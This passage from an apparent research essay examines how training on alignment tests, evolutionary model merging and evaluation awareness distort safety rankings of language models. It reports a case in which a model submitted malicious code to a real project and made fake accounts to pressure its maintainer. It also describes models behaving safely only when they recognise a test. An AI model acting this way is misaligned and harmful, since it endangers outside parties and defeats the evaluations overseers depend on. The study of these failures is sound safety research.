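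$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the test separates aligned from misaligned models, and the second is the odds of alignment before testing. In MacDermott's example these are 9 and 1/9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test may reduce the first factor to 1, in which case passing is no longer evidence of alignment. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would still be better off than with the 50% from selection.

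The reply suggests that this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a good result and its values may still be forming. The compute needed to produce each candidate also matters. Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer needs five or six attempts per success, which takes little compute for merges but a great deal for full training runs.

Neither argument is enough to decide which signals to train on, because nobody knows in advance how much training on a given test would raise the share of aligned models. A developer with several tests can train on some and keep the others for selection, but this works only if the selection tests catch failures that the training tests miss.

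### Misreadings that pass from parent to child

Evolutionary search falls between the two cases. Mutation and merging produce new candidates without regard to the surrogate, whereas training would adjust a model's weights to lower its surrogate score. The search therefore finds a model that the surrogate scores wrongly only by chance. But every generation after the first descends from models with good surrogate scores. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, which is a step towards training on them, but thinks that in practice this causes far fewer problems than training does.

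Bayes' rule still holds in each generation, but its inputs can change. Suppose the search starts with MacDermott's 10% of aligned models and breeds only from those that pass the test, half of which are aligned. If the children inherit alignment but the test's errors on them are independent of its errors on their parents, 90% of the models that pass in the second generation are aligned, and 99% in the third. If the children also inherit whatever let misaligned parents pass, all the children pass and the aligned share stays at 50%, so repeated selection gains nothing over a single round.

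Inherited mistakes do more damage if the search breeds only from the best-scoring models instead of from every model that passes. In the example with 1% misread models, suppose the best-scoring 10% become parents and each child has one parent. Misread models make up 1% of the first generation but 10% of its parents. If all their children inherit the misreading, misread models make up 10% of the second generation and all of its parents. If only half of their children inherit it, misread models make up all of the parents one generation later.

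So a team needs to know why the surrogate scored a model wrongly. If the error came from a chance choice of test prompts, it won't carry over to models merged from that one, provided they are tested on different prompts. But if the model tends to do something that misleads the judge, such as adding disclaimers, a merge could easily preserve that behaviour.

Engineers have seen searches go wrong like this at false optima, where the surrogate overrates a parent and the offspring close to it. Pre-selection avoids the problem because every parent has had a true evaluation.

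Direct evidence for language models seems to be missing. MERGE³ evolves merged models with a low-compute evaluator, but Mencattini and colleagues don't track whether the evaluator's errors build up over the generations. The nearest work, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), presents a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, but it studies reinforcement learning rather than merging. A team could test merges by running the full evaluation on a few random models from each generation and checking whether the surrogate overestimates their scores by more in later generations.

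### Candidates that recognise a test

A model can also fool an evaluator by recognising that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to Baum, a model that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to respect safety rules only during that training. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, points out that the resulting error can go either way. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

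Awareness changes the order of candidates only if they differ in it or react to it differently. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails as often as in real use. If its failure rate in real use is $y$ and it recognises a share $a$ of the test prompts, its measured rate is

$$s = (1-a)\,y$$

If $a$ is the same for every candidate, the order is correct, just as when a judge is equally lenient with all of them. But suppose one model fails 10% of the time in real use and recognises 80% of the prompts, while another fails 6% of the time and recognises 20%. Their measured rates are 2% and 4.8%, so the less safe model ranks first.

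Re-evaluation may not correct this, because the full evaluation is also a test. If the first model recognises it as a test as often as it recognises the surrogate, every measure of agreement between the two evaluations will be high, even though both are wrong about real use.

There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from those from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for all six models.

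Models also seem to differ in how aware they are of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families and found that this awareness depends mainly on instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and much less on size. Candidates fine-tuned differently from the same base model could therefore differ in awareness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model, Beam, was significantly less likely to mention being tested than another model, Inkling 1T.

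A model's awareness that it is being tested can also affect safety results. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The best evidence on how awareness might affect a ranking comes from an investigation that the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. In July, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

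Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, measured how common this behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They gave each model a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and checked whether it would attack someone outside the challenge. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason they gave in their reasoning when they didn't.

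| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

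The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from awareness of being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

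GPT-6 Astra's result may be wrong in the other direction. In 89% of its runs, it said that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often in a real setting. If the test makes the newer Claude models look safer than they are and GPT-6 Astra look less safe than it is, the gap between them in real use could be much smaller than the gap in the table, though nothing in the study shows that their order would reverse.

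The tie at the bottom might also break on an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into practical barriers.

The study also shows how badly a very quick test can do. In a re-creation of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models directly whether the attack would harm real people, and separately let them carry on with the task. All seven consistently said it would, but six still attacked frequently, while Opus 5.5 never did. A team that ranked the models by their answers would have found them about equally safe. When Mythos 5's notes on the task so far included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

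A developer can compare candidates' awareness of being tested by searching their responses for remarks about it. *Beam Model Technical Report* did this for test prompts and real traffic, and found that Beam mentioned testing about as often in both, except in the jailbreak evaluation. If a candidate mentions testing much more often in tests than in real use, its safety score is less trustworthy than its rivals' scores. But the report warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so, and Google's training run shows that penalising such remarks could simply make them rarer.
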